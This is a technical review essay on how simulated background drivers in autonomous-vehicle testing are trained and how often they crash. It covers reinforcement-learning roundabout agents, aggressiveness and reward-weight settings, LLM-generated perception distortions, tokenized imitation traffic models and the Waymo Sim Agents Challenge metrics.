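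Such rewards are common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked, under nine published driving rewards. The crash scored higher under seven of them. It also scores higher under the roundabout reward if one ignores discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, because both cars lose 1 but the one that crashes has earned something for its speed along the way. They also calculated that, even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do and still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

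Knox and colleagues acknowledge the usual defence of mild penalties, that a beginner punished too heavily for crashing may learn to stand still. They propose starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. This is clearly better for a car that will carry passengers, but background vehicles should take the risks that people take. Nobody chose the constants in the roundabout reward to match human risk-taking, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the right number of crashes.

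Some crashes result from limits on how the cars can move, not from the reward. The cars can brake at only 2 m/s², a comfortable rate, and they can't swerve. A car travelling at 8 m/s needs 16 m to stop, whereas braking hard at 8 m/s² would stop it in 4 m. A person could therefore avoid some collisions that these cars can't. Bacchiani also trained cars that steer, on a larger three-lane roundabout, but designed that version to teach navigation more than human-like behaviour.

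Accidents can also happen by chance. The network gives every action a probability above zero so that the cars keep trying different actions during training. If the simulator still draws actions from those probabilities after training, a car will occasionally accelerate when it should brake. The network also learns little about rare dangers. The training curves in the thesis cover about 120,000 trips, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips has almost no influence on the network.

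The crashes that look most human come from misjudging other drivers. A car can see where the others are, but it has to infer from their movements how aggressive they are and how much time they have left. Two cars can each act as if the other will give way. Impatience near the time limit is also recognizably human, unlike a random press of the accelerator or a crash that normal brakes would have prevented. The paper's success ratio counts all of these failures together.

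Developers can prevent such crashes without changing the reward much. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used a similar reward, with +1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 to 5 for a collision, but let the car choose only among actions that a separate calculation had found safe. The car had no collisions in the tests, even when it picked among those actions at random. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise put safety into fixed constraints outside the learned part of the system. Such constraints make sense for the vehicle under test, but applying them to the background vehicles would produce another simulator without collisions.

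### Parallel roads and repeated actions

Bacchiani and colleagues compared training on one copy of the roundabout with training on four copies at once. They also tried action repeat, in which the car holds each chosen action for four steps. To save time, they used a simplified version in which cars could not exceed their target speed.

| | One roundabout | Four roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions repeated | learned the task | learned it more steadily, with slightly better results |
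| Actions not repeated | learned the task | failed to learn it |

With repeated actions, the cars on four roundabouts took longer to start improving but then improved faster. Bacchiani and colleagues suggest that the corrections sent to the central network conflict at first, because many cars are driving almost at random, and agree once the cars begin to drive sensibly. Without repetition, the early driving is even more erratic because a car can switch between accelerating and braking ten times a second, and with four roundabouts the network never recovered. The thesis describes only one trained network for each setting, so luck could explain some of the difference between the two successful four-step runs, but it is less likely to explain the complete failure.

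After training, cars reached their goals more often when they could choose a new action at every step than when they had to repeat actions, even though they had learned with repetition. This is probably because a car that repeats an action for 0.4 seconds at 8 m/s travels more than 3 m before it can respond to anything new. Average speed hardly changed. Each point on the graphs is an average over 5,000 trips.

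This matters for anyone who wants to use the crashes as evidence, because the same network on the same road has more or fewer accidents depending on the delay, a technical setting with no equivalent in a human driver. The researchers introduced the delay to stabilise learning and did not fit it to people, though someone could defend it as a crude reaction time.

### The case for keeping the accidents

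Bacchiani and colleagues say in their conclusion that their simulator is not collision-free, but that its success ratio is close to 1 when the cars have safe settings. They accept that some applications may need a collision-free simulator, but they aimed to simulate real driving, where errors and accidents happen. They write that modelling these "may lead to the development of more robust high-level maneuver modules".

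A success ratio close to 1 can still mean frequent crashes. If trips are 100 m long and one in 1,000 ends in a collision, the ratio is 0.999, but the car crashes about once every 62 miles. The rate for Michigan's drivers is about 5,000 times lower, and unreported bumps and the extra risk of roundabouts are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The claim about robustness is a conjecture about training. The paper trains no manoeuvre module, so it can't show that accidents help one, and it does not discuss using the simulator to measure a crash rate. In the thesis, Bacchiani argues more fully that because the cars may crash or drive too aggressively, the simulator includes dangerous corner cases, and a module trained there should learn to handle them. This is reasonable, since a module can't learn to avoid a kind of driver it has never encountered. Bacchiani also notes that developers could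 add "suicidal drivers" to the traffic by rewarding a car for crashing whenever a special input is on.

Testing the conjecture would require training two identical modules, one among drivers that have accidents and one among drivers that don't, and then giving both the same test. Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari instead compared the module they trained in 2020 with fixed-gap rules in the same simulated traffic, so its 98.9% success rate shows that it had learned to negotiate with those particular cars. They also showed ten people footage from a real roundabout and asked when they would enter. The module's choices matched theirs in 81% to 85% of frames, but the recording car stood still at the stop line throughout, so none of those choices could lead to a collision.

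The group's next paper, *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi, 2020), tested modules on a roundabout where none of them had trained. The earlier module crashed in 9.3% of runs. A module trained on five other roundabouts did no better, at 10.9%, but adding noise to its training reduced this to 2.1%. The noise included errors in the position and size of other cars, cars that briefly vanished from view, and distorted paths. The best version also reserved one roundabout for selecting the most successful network, and it crashed in 0.9% of runs. The researchers trained the background drivers on every roundabout in the study so that these drivers would "behave as good as possible". They did not vary how often the background drivers crashed, so the results don't count against the original conjecture, but they show that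 a module can become much more robust without more accidents around it.

*LCSim* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the missing experiment. It trains driving agents in traffic with different driving styles, including an adversarial one in which nearby cars close in on the learner. But an agent could learn to cope with cars that close in deliberately without getting any better at coping with cars that make mistakes.

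Bacchiani and colleagues also did not compare their simulated accidents with real ones. They took the roundabout's layout from a real one in Parma, but the simulated drivers learned without any data on how people drive there, how often they crash, or who is usually at fault. The paper therefore gives no evidence that its crashes resemble those on the real roundabout in kind or number.

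## How do aggressiveness and cruising speed change the traffic?

All the cars in Bacchiani and colleagues' simulated roundabout share one neural network, so they would all drive alike if they received the same inputs. In real traffic, some drivers are in more of a hurry than others. To reproduce some of that variety, the researchers used two of the network's numerical inputs as settings: the elapsed-time ratio, which controls aggressiveness, and the target speed.

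### Telling a driver that it is late

The elapsed-time ratio reaches 1 at the time limit, and during training the network learned to hurry as the ratio approached 1. After training, Bacchiani and colleagues set the ratio by hand and held it constant for the whole trip. They also fixed the remaining distance to an imaginary goal. A car set to 0.9 drives as if it were always about to run out of time, while a car set to 0.1 doesn't rush and lets others go first.

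To test the setting, the researchers filled the roundabout with six cars that had random aggressiveness levels and added a driver whose level they knew. They recorded that driver's average speed and how often it reached its goal, averaged across 5,000 trips per data point. As aggressiveness rose, the driver went faster and had more accidents. Both trends continued at levels below 0 and above 1, which never occurred in training. This helps a tester who wants an unusually reckless driver, but because no real clock could show 1.3, the training doesn't guarantee how a driver with that setting will behave, and another network might produce quite different behavior.

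The experiment measured outcomes for only one driver in the roundabout. Each of that driver's crashes involved another car, so the other cars were presumably at greater risk too, but the paper doesn't report how much greater. In a test, the vehicle being tested would be one of those other cars. The setting also raises speed and risk together, so the experiment can't show what happens when a driver accepts smaller gaps without driving faster.

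### Setting the cruising speed

Bacchiani and colleagues also tested drivers with different target speeds, all at an aggressiveness of 0.5. A higher target raised the average speed without lowering the success rate, and targets outside the training range of 5 to 8 m/s (11 to 18 mph) also had the expected effect.

The speed reward explains how the setting works. For a target of 7 m/s, the reward per step is

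at 6 m/s: 0.001 × 6/7 ≈ +0.00086

at 7 m/s: +0.001

at 8 m/s: 0.001 − 0.03 × (8 − 7)/7 ≈ −0.0033

The penalty for driving 1 m/s below the target speed is about 0.00014 per step, and the penalty for driving 1 m/s above it is 30 times as large. A car therefore settles at or just below its target when the road is clear. It can still exceed the target when that helps, for instance to stop another car from pulling in, because the penalty for one second at 8 m/s is only about 0.04.

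These rewards are too small to make a driver risk a crash. Even if a car drove at exactly its target speed forever, its discounted speed reward would total only 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, a tenth of the crash penalty. The clock affects risk-taking much more because it changes how close the timeout penalty appears. Moving a timeout from 100 decisions away to 10 changes its discounted value from −0.37 to −0.90, a difference more than five times the maximum discounted speed reward.

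Faster cars did not crash more, which is still a little surprising because a car at 8 m/s needs about 10 m more to stop than one at 5 m/s. They probably learned to leave more room, since the reward requires larger distances at higher speeds. The success rate also doesn't measure how severe a crash is. A crash at either speed counts as one failure, even though a car has more than 2.5 times as much kinetic energy at 8 m/s as at 5 m/s. The result comes from a small roundabout with light traffic, so it doesn't show that cruising speed is harmless on a motorway.

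### Drivers with different priorities

In more recent self-play simulators, the settings are the reward weights. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to control cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians over 1.6 billion km of simulated travel. Each road user had its own random weights for the parts of the reward, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. The network received these weights as inputs and learned to drive under many combinations, so a tester can later choose one without retraining it. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Drivers could not see each other's weights, so they had to cope with behaviour they couldn't predict.

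A driver in the roundabout takes risks because it has false information about the time, whereas a driver with a low collision weight takes them because it trained with a smaller penalty for crashing. A given collision weight therefore has a clearer meaning, at least within the range used in training.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked whether the weights really produce different drivers. They trained a network on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with this penalty for hitting another vehicle:

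penalty = C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the car's speed in m/s and C is its collision weight, a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a driver with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 in a crash, less than half of the 0.25 it earns for reaching the next waypoint on its route.

Pairs of drivers who both had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a weight below 0.1. If the 49% includes crashes between two such drivers, a pair with one such driver was about 3.6 times as likely to crash as a pair with none, and a pair with two was about 13 times as likely. When one driver's weight was very low, the other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what one driver can do to prevent a crash, and careful software would face the same limits in traffic like this.

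These figures come from the last tenth of training, when the drivers were still experimenting. Drivers with weights below 0.5 also continued after a collision and could crash again, which may inflate their share. Equal steps in a weight do not have equal effects. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement.

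The names researchers give to combinations of weights can mislead. Distelzweig and colleagues made aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one network. The table shows some of the weights, how far each kind of driver strayed from the path of the person it replaced, and how often a planner trained by self-play caused a crash when driving among them. All results are for the same 1,000 busy scenes.

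| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Maximum speed at the goal | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Penalty weight for harsh driving | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Average distance from the recorded human position | 7.3 m | 9.5 m | 9.8 m |
| Runs in which the planner caused a crash | 0.9% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The cautious driver is not set to avoid collisions any more strongly than the normal one. It differs mainly in having to arrive more slowly and drive more gently. When Distelzweig and colleagues put each driver among rule-based cars, the aggressive one crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can cause conflicts.

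All five planners in the study caused the fewest crashes in aggressive traffic, but the last row does not establish that such traffic is the safest. The count leaves out most crashes in which an aggressive driver hits the planner's car, such as those from behind, and aggressive traffic might be expected to add these crashes. The simulator also removes each background vehicle when it reaches its goal or crashes. Aggressive drivers reach their goals more often, so they may leave the planner with an emptier road. The planner may also have learned to expect assertive drivers, since it trained only with copies of itself.

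*SPACeR* (2025) used more extreme weights. Some of its 22 separately trained networks had negative penalties, which rewarded them for colliding or leaving the road. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses driving styles to improve the driving software, by searching for ways to recover from situations in which it failed. Searching with only the cautious style led to fewer at-fault collisions than searching with only the aggressive style, but the software also reached its destination less often, so the method uses several styles.

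### Drivers with a different view of the road

A driver can also take risks because it misjudges its surroundings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built HDSim on this idea in *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*. Each background vehicle has an ordinary driving program that takes a view of the road from above as its input. A large language model writes code that distorts this view before the program receives it. The code can make the cars ahead appear further away than they are for an aggressive driver, or make straight lane markings appear curved for a drunk one. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), describes 16 functions for altering the view and 62 example scripts that show the language model how to use them.

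HDSim combines three kinds of influence on a simulated driver. Personality lasts for the whole run, a physical state such as drunkenness or fatigue changes at intervals, and distraction occurs at random. Because the driving program stays the same, an engineer investigating a crash can compare the real scene with what the driver saw.

Li and colleagues tested InterFuser, a driving system that uses cameras and lidar, among 30 of these vehicles in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser drove ten routes three times each. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, was 100 when every background driver was normal.

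| Style of all 30 background drivers | Fall in InterFuser's score |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 21.9% |
| Distracted | 35.4% |
| Fatigued | 38.1% |
| Drunk | 52.3% |
| Aggressive | 54.5% |
| Aggressive and drunk | 64.7% |
| Cautious and drunk | 14.7% |

The effects of the styles don't simply add up, since traffic that was both cautious and drunk lowered the score less than traffic that was only cautious or only drunk. Li and colleagues say their results reveal "68% more failures", but this appears to refer to a 67.6% fall in the driving score of another system, AIM, among aggressive drivers. That fall doesn't measure how many more failures occurred, because a single serious collision can take away much of a vehicle's score. The experiment gives good evidence that these driving systems struggle with unfamiliar traffic, but much weaker evidence about how many more crashes they would have.

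The *driver's risk field* changes how much danger a driver perceives and how much of it the driver will accept. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, gave each point around the car two values. One is the cost of being there, which is high for a tree or another vehicle. The other is the field itself, which represents the driver's belief about where the car might end up. Perceived risk is the product of the two, added up over all points:

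risk = Σ cost(x, y) × field(x, y)

Along the car's predicted path, the height of the field at a distance s ahead is

a(s) = p × (s − vt)²

where v is the speed, t is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and p sets how steep the field is. The field reaches a distance of vt, and its height at the car itself is pv²t². Driving 20% faster therefore extends its reach by 20% and raises its height at the car by 44%. The simulated driver aims for a desired speed but slows or steers to keep its perceived risk below a personal threshold. A higher threshold, or a smaller p or t, makes it accept narrower margins.

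Kolekar and colleagues fitted "normal" and "sport" versions of the model to one 25-year-old volunteer, who completed ten simulator drives in their usual style and ten with instructions to go faster. They also compared the model with published studies of human driving in seven situations. Like people, it cut corners, slowed in narrow lanes and moved away from parked cars. This supports the model as a description of ordinary driving, but provides little evidence about how often such drivers crash. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* applied a similar idea to two drivers merging, and found that changing their risk thresholds produced behaviour that "can be interpreted as more aggressive or conservative".

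*Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, 2022) used these drivers to look for weaknesses in driving software. The drivers followed recorded paths, but the model controlled their speed. Each could be aggressive or cautious, so a scene with ten of them had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. For each scene, the method searched for the combination that brought vehicles closest together and caused the most accidents. In 1,250 four-second scenes, each of two driving programs had one collision when the other cars replayed their recorded motion and eight when the other cars had the worst settings. Nearly all were rear collisions, which Du traced to the programs driving passively when another car approached from behind. That fault is worth fixing, but eight in 1,250 is not a crash rate, because the method chose the worst mix of drivers for each scene.

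### How the mix of drivers changes a crash rate

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that a vehicle under test crashes once in every 1,000 encounters with an aggressive driver and once in every 100,000 encounters with anyone else. If a share p of its encounters are with aggressive drivers, then

crash rate = p × 0.001 + (1 − p) × 0.00001, in crashes per encounter.

| Encounters with aggressive drivers | Crashes per 100,000 encounters | One crash in about |
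|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 50,000 encounters |
| 5% | 5.95 | 17,000 encounters |
| 20% | 20.80 | 4,800 encounters |

The software is the same in every row, but its crash rate rises more than tenfold. If human drivers crashed once in 25,000 such encounters, the first row would make the vehicle look twice as safe as a human driver, and the second would make it look about 50% more dangerous. A tester who doesn't know whether the true share is 1% or 5% can't tell which comparison is right.

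The share in this formula is a share of encounters, not of drivers. If aggressive drivers meet twice as many vehicles as others because they drive faster and overtake more, then 5% of drivers account for about 9.5% of encounters. The formula also assumes that the risk from one kind of driver doesn't depend on who else is on the road, but HDSim's results suggest that it can. Li and colleagues tested InterFuser against three driving styles. Its score fell by 48% to 65%, or about 58% on average, when every driver had the same style, but by only 37% when each style controlled a third of the traffic. Mixed traffic can also be more dangerous than the average suggests. In the study by Distelzweig and colleagues, the learned driver SMART caused crashes in about 8% of runs on average across separate tests with aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, but in 11% when the three kinds of driver shared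 the road. Testers therefore have to simulate the mix itself, because averaging the results for each kind of driver can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A stress test needs a wide range of drivers and can include far more reckless ones than real traffic does, so none of this matters much for that purpose. Estimating a crash rate, however, requires a mix of drivers measured from real traffic. Random aggressiveness levels, like those in the roundabout, give variety, but there is no evidence that drivers in Parma are spread over the same levels in the same proportions.

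### When does "aggressiveness" describe people?

Before testers can measure how many drivers are aggressive, they need to know what human driving an aggressiveness setting such as 0.8 corresponds to. The most direct check is to record people on the same road and measure the gaps they accept, how closely they follow, their speed, and how often they yield. If 0.8 matches the gaps that impatient people accept but makes the car follow much more closely than they do, a single number can't describe these drivers.

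The driving styles also have to be in the right order. In the results from Distelzweig and colleagues, the aggressive driver stayed closest to the recorded human paths, probably because its speed was closest to the recorded average, so an ordinary person may drive more like the driver labelled "aggressive" than the one labelled "normal". All three styles were less realistic than SMART, which learned from people. On a standard measure of realism, the recorded drivers score 0.80, SMART scored 0.74, and the three styles scored 0.65 to 0.68, about the same as rule-based cars. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* warns that drivers trained only by self-play can develop "alien driving conventions", and changing their reward weights doesn't fix this.

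Li and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to check simulated driving styles. Five people with two to three years of driving experience sorted 3,901 recorded trajectories into aggressive, cautious, fatigued and distracted driving. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to HDSim's drivers. The aggressive and cautious styles scored about 98%, fatigue 73% and distraction 45%, where 100% is perfect agreement. The check did not include the drunk style. A high score for the aggressive style means that the simulated drivers resemble those the annotators called aggressive, but a short trajectory doesn't show whether a driver was tired, late or always drives that way.

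Temperament should persist from one trip to the next, but a setting based on a clock resembles being late, which could happen to anyone. Researchers would have to follow the same people over many trips to separate temperament from haste. *PersonaDrive* (2026) describes two other sources of evidence: recordings of drivers told to adopt a style, and MAVERIC, a system that combines a person's driving data with questionnaire answers. Telling drivers which style to adopt makes the label certain, but someone told to drive aggressively in a simulator risks nothing. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reverses the direction of most self-play methods by inferring a style from recorded driving. It expresses that style in terms of a fixed set of rewards and uses the result to guide simulated drivers, so the settings are at least based on how people drove.

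Even a setting that reproduces people's gaps, speeds and habits could produce the wrong number of crashes. People who pull into small gaps may watch the other car closely and brake hard if it doesn't slow down. The cars in the 2019 roundabout can't do this. Checking the number of crashes requires crash records for drivers whose everyday driving has also been recorded.

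## How often do current learned drivers crash, and why are most of those crashes errors?

Drivers that learn from recordings crash far more often than the people they copy. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used models on eight-second scenes. With SMART, 5.5% of simulated road users collided with another, and with CAT-K, which gives the same kind of model a further round of training, 4.7% did. A car at 30 mph covers about 0.067 miles in eight seconds, and at the Michigan rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, a human driver would have about 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes over that distance. The simulated and human figures count different things, so their raw ratio overstates the gap, but even a corrected ratio is in the thousands.

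### Traffic as a string of tokens

SMART and CAT-K generate traffic much as a language model generates text. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. In these traffic models, a token is half a second of movement, such as carrying straight on at 10 m/s or slowing down and bearing left. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, which developers obtain by grouping similar pieces of recorded movement.

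A simulation of eight seconds works like this:

1. The model receives a map and one second of recorded movement for every road user.
2. For each road user, it computes how probable every token is as the next move.
3. It picks one token for each of them at random, according to those probabilities and usually from only the few dozen most likely tokens.
4. The simulator moves everyone by half a second.
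5. The new positions become part of the input, and the process returns to step 2 until it has produced 16 tokens for each road user.

Training is a form of imitation learning that makes each recorded driver's actual next move more probable.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BehaviorGPT* that a model with tokens of a tenth of a second can do well in training by repeating the last token, because a car's motion barely changes in that time. It then learns little about how drivers respond to each other. Their own model, which won the 2024 edition of Waymo's simulation contest with only 3 million weights, predicts several time steps at once. But each vehicle plans its next piece of movement independently of what the others are about to do, so two cars can choose the same gap, and neither can respond until its next decision.

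### How small errors accumulate

During training, the model's input always comes from a recording, but in simulation the model generates all of its input after the first second. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch covariate shift.

Suppose a simulated car is going round a bend, and the token selected for it is slightly too straight. After half a second, the car is 20 cm from where a human driver would have been, which is well within the range of normal driving. The next token adds another 20 cm and leaves the car pointing slightly the wrong way. After two seconds, it is almost a metre off course and heading for the opposite lane. Very few drivers in the recordings were in that position, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. The car's odd position is also part of the input for predicting nearby cars, so those predictions get worse too.

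A simple calculation shows why the length of the simulation matters. Say a driver makes a serious error with probability ε at each step and never recovers. An error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. For a small ε, the expected number of spoiled steps is about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and 16 steps, that is 0.136, compared with 0.016 if each error affected only its own step. Doubling the simulation to 16 seconds almost quadruples the 0.136. Errors are also more likely in scenes with more road users. With 30 road users, the chance that at least one makes such an error within 16 steps is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38%, even though each one chooses well 99.9% of the time.

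In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) saw what looks like this effect in a model trained only on recordings. When they let it choose a new path ten times a second instead of twice, its collision score fell from 0.87 to 0.45, where 1 is the best possible, presumably because it was feeding its own errors back in five times as often. Deciding more often should otherwise help a driver react, and it did help Bacchiani and colleagues' roundabout drivers, which had learned by driving.

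CAT-K tries to fix this with an extra round of training. The model continues from its own output, taking whichever of its likely moves stays closest to the recording, so the recording still shows what the driver should do next. Chen and colleagues object that this trains the model on only one way of driving through each scene. CAT-K also can't supply moves that are rare in the data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with CAT-K often left the road or entered the wrong lane in sharp turns, for which the vocabulary has few tokens.

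### What Waymo's contest rewards

Researchers usually compare these models using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues launched in 2023. A model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The contest scores how probable the recorded future is under the model, rather than simply how close the simulated paths are to the recorded ones, because a driver at a junction might reasonably turn or go straight on. For speed, for example, the evaluation software builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures and looks up how often the real driver's speed occurs in it.

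The 2023 rules combined nine such measurements, including acceleration, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the edge of the road. Collisions and leaving the road counted double, so each made up 2/11 (18%) of the total. By 2025, the evaluation also covered running red lights. The best scores are now close together. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compares nine recent models, with scores from 0.7731 to 0.7865.

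The collision measurement records whether each road user touched another at any point in the eight seconds. If a driver did not crash in the recording but crashes in k of the 32 simulated futures, the score for that driver is roughly

(32 − k)/32

A driver that crashes once scores 0.97, one that crashes eight times scores 0.75, and only one that never crashes gets the full score. This is because the score measures how closely the driver agrees with the recording, and almost nobody crashes in the recordings.

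The contest can't test whether rare crashes are realistic because its recordings are too short and too safe. The test set has 44,520 scenes. Even if each contained 128 cars travelling at 30 mph, drivers who crashed at the Michigan rate would have only about one reported crash in the whole set. In scenes without a crash, a model that never crashes would score 1 on this measurement, a model with the human crash rate would score about 0.9999998, and a model that crashed ten times too often would score about 0.999998. These differences are too small to notice when models' total scores differ in the third or fourth decimal place. The measurement can detect drivers that crash thousands of times too often, but it can't distinguish a realistic crash rate from zero.

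### Which rate to compare with people

Wang and colleagues counted collisions in three ways, using about 880 of Waymo's recorded scenes. CRAFT is their method for reducing them.

| Traffic | All road users that collide | Moving road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | not given | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| SMART | 5.5% | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 4.7% | 3.41% | 15.7% |
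| SMART with CRAFT | 4.0% | 2.60% | 11.9% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 3.9% | 2.46% | 10.8% |

The well-known figures of 5.5% and 4.7% are therefore shares of road users, including parked cars. A collision means that two road users' bounding boxes overlap, and the boxes around parked cars sometimes overlap before the simulation begins. When stationary vehicles are excluded, CAT-K no longer looks safer than SMART, although the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

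In the replayed recordings, some boxes still overlap even among moving vehicles. If these overlaps were real crashes, people driving at 30 mph would crash about once every 12 miles, so almost all of the overlaps must come from perception software drawing a box slightly too large or in the wrong place. Subtracting them from CAT-K's collision rate leaves about 2.85% of moving road users colliding per eight seconds. The correction is rough because simulated cars don't stay in the positions where the recorded boxes overlapped.

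The human figure also needs adjusting, because the Michigan rate counts a collision between two cars once, whereas the simulated rate counts both cars. The comparable human rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so CAT-K's road users crash about 70,000 times as often as people. However, police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator counts. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a much higher human rate of one crash per 24,800 km, from a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. That is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per eight seconds at 30 mph, which reduces the ratio to about 6,600.

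So even if CAT-K reproduced every human crash at the right frequency, those would be about one in 6,600 of its crashes. Waymo selected its scenes for interactions between road users, which may make them riskier than average driving, but hardly thousands of times riskier.

The collision rate also depends on how many tokens the model chooses from. The same CAT-K network had collisions in 13.9% of scenes when it chose each move from its 16 most likely tokens, 15.7% when it chose from 32, and 19.4% when it chose from 64.

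### What the recording car could not see

Some mistakes come from the training data. If a driver brakes for a broken-down lorry that is hidden from the recording car, the recording shows someone braking on a clear road. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on many such cases learns to brake without a reason. In simulation, the cars it controls stop in the middle of the road with no lorry ahead, and the vehicle under test may run into them.

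In one example, a car slowed down and dropped out of the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K slowed it to a stop with nothing in front of it. CRAFT kept it moving, which seems more sensible, but CAT-K scored higher on the contest's realism formula (0.612 against 0.510) because its car stayed closer to the recorded movement.

CRAFT leaves the traffic model unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of its moves. Wang and colleagues took the first second of 15,000 recorded scenes and had CAT-K continue each one 32 times. Fixed rules then marked every half-second in which a road user collided, stopped for no reason, broke a traffic-light rule, left the road, drove the wrong way or jittered back and forth. About 13% of the half-seconds were faulty. Collisions made up 38% of the faults and unexplained stops 27%. A second network learned from these labels to give each possible move a score,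 R, between 0 and 1, based on everything in the simulated scene. During simulation, CRAFT multiplies the probability of each move by e²ᴿ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose CAT-K gives braking for no reason a probability of 60% and carrying on 40%, and the second network scores them 0.1 and 0.9. The new weights are 0.6 × e⁰·² ≈ 0.73 and 0.4 × e¹·⁸ ≈ 2.42, so the probability of braking falls to 23%.

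With this filter, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, the 31.2% reduction that Wang and colleagues report. The reduction was 28% for moving road users and 17% for all road users. But when the filter was five times as strong, 19.4% of scenes had a collision, more than with no filter.

The improvement does not show that hidden causes were the main problem. The second network learned from collisions of every kind, so it also suppresses those caused by accumulated errors or by two cars choosing the same gap.

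The filter also seems to make the traffic less varied. The average distance between the 32 simulated futures and the recording fell slightly, from 3.88 m to 3.55 m, but the distance for the closest future rose from 1.99 m to 3.34 m. The closest future is then hardly closer than the average one, so the 32 must be very similar. Wang and colleagues attribute CRAFT's lower realism score (0.719, against 0.765 for CAT-K alone) to the gaps in the recordings, but the loss of variety would also lower a score that rewards diverse futures. Variety matters for a safety test because dangerous encounters often begin with an unusual driver.

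AutoWorld provides more direct evidence that missing information causes collisions. Unlike SMART, it starts with random movements for all road users and refines them together over many steps. It also has a separate network that uses raw lidar data to predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. A lorry blocks lidar too, but lidar records the lorry's shape, which is lost when software reduces a scene to boxes and lines.

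Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this on the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users. A model that received only boxes and lines had a collision rate of 58.0%. A similar model that also received lidar had a rate of 42.7%, and AutoWorld had a rate of 14.6%. The comparison with and without lidar is more informative about Wang and colleagues' theory, because AutoWorld differs from the other two models in several ways, including a sampling method that steers the simulation away from collisions.

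Across nuPlan as a whole, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a collision rate of 8.14% for AutoWorld and 23.91% for OMEGA, an earlier model. They do not specify in the main text whether the rate is a share of vehicles or of scenes. Another model, GUMP, had a rate of 23.81% in this test, while Wang and colleagues found that it caused collisions in 36.3% of scenes but for only 4.06% of moving road users. The rates in the AutoWorld paper therefore look more like shares of scenes, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different recordings. Because the unit is uncertain, comparing 8.14% with CAT-K's 4.7%, or dividing it by the human rate, would be wrong.

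In those tests, AutoWorld also controlled the car that stands in for the vehicle under test. When separate driving software controlled that car instead, its collision rate with the simulated traffic was 10.5% with one program and 13.1% with another. These rates are closer to what a tester would see.

### Drivers trained to reach a goal

Self-play drivers practice recovering from their own mistakes, and they can crash much less. Cornelisse and colleagues gave theirs a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and subtracted 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 nine-second scenes that the drivers had not trained on, an average of 99.81% of the vehicles in each scene reached their goals and 0.44% collided. Nearly 9% of scenes still contained some kind of failure.

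Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that these learned drivers crash about once every 30 minutes. At 30 mph, that is one crash every 15 miles, still about 1,000 times the rate of the ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Some of the worst scenes were roundabouts, fast highways and crowded junctions. In others, drivers with distant goals tried to squeeze through narrow gaps before their time ran out, much like the late drivers in Bacchiani and colleagues' roundabout.

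The paper compares its 0.44% collision rate with rates of 5% to 6% for the best imitation models of 2024, but the self-play drivers had an easier task. Their simulation had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and each car disappeared when it reached its goal. Some cars also started beside their goals and hardly had to move. Excluding those cars raised the collision rate in the training scenes from 0.38% to 0.5%.

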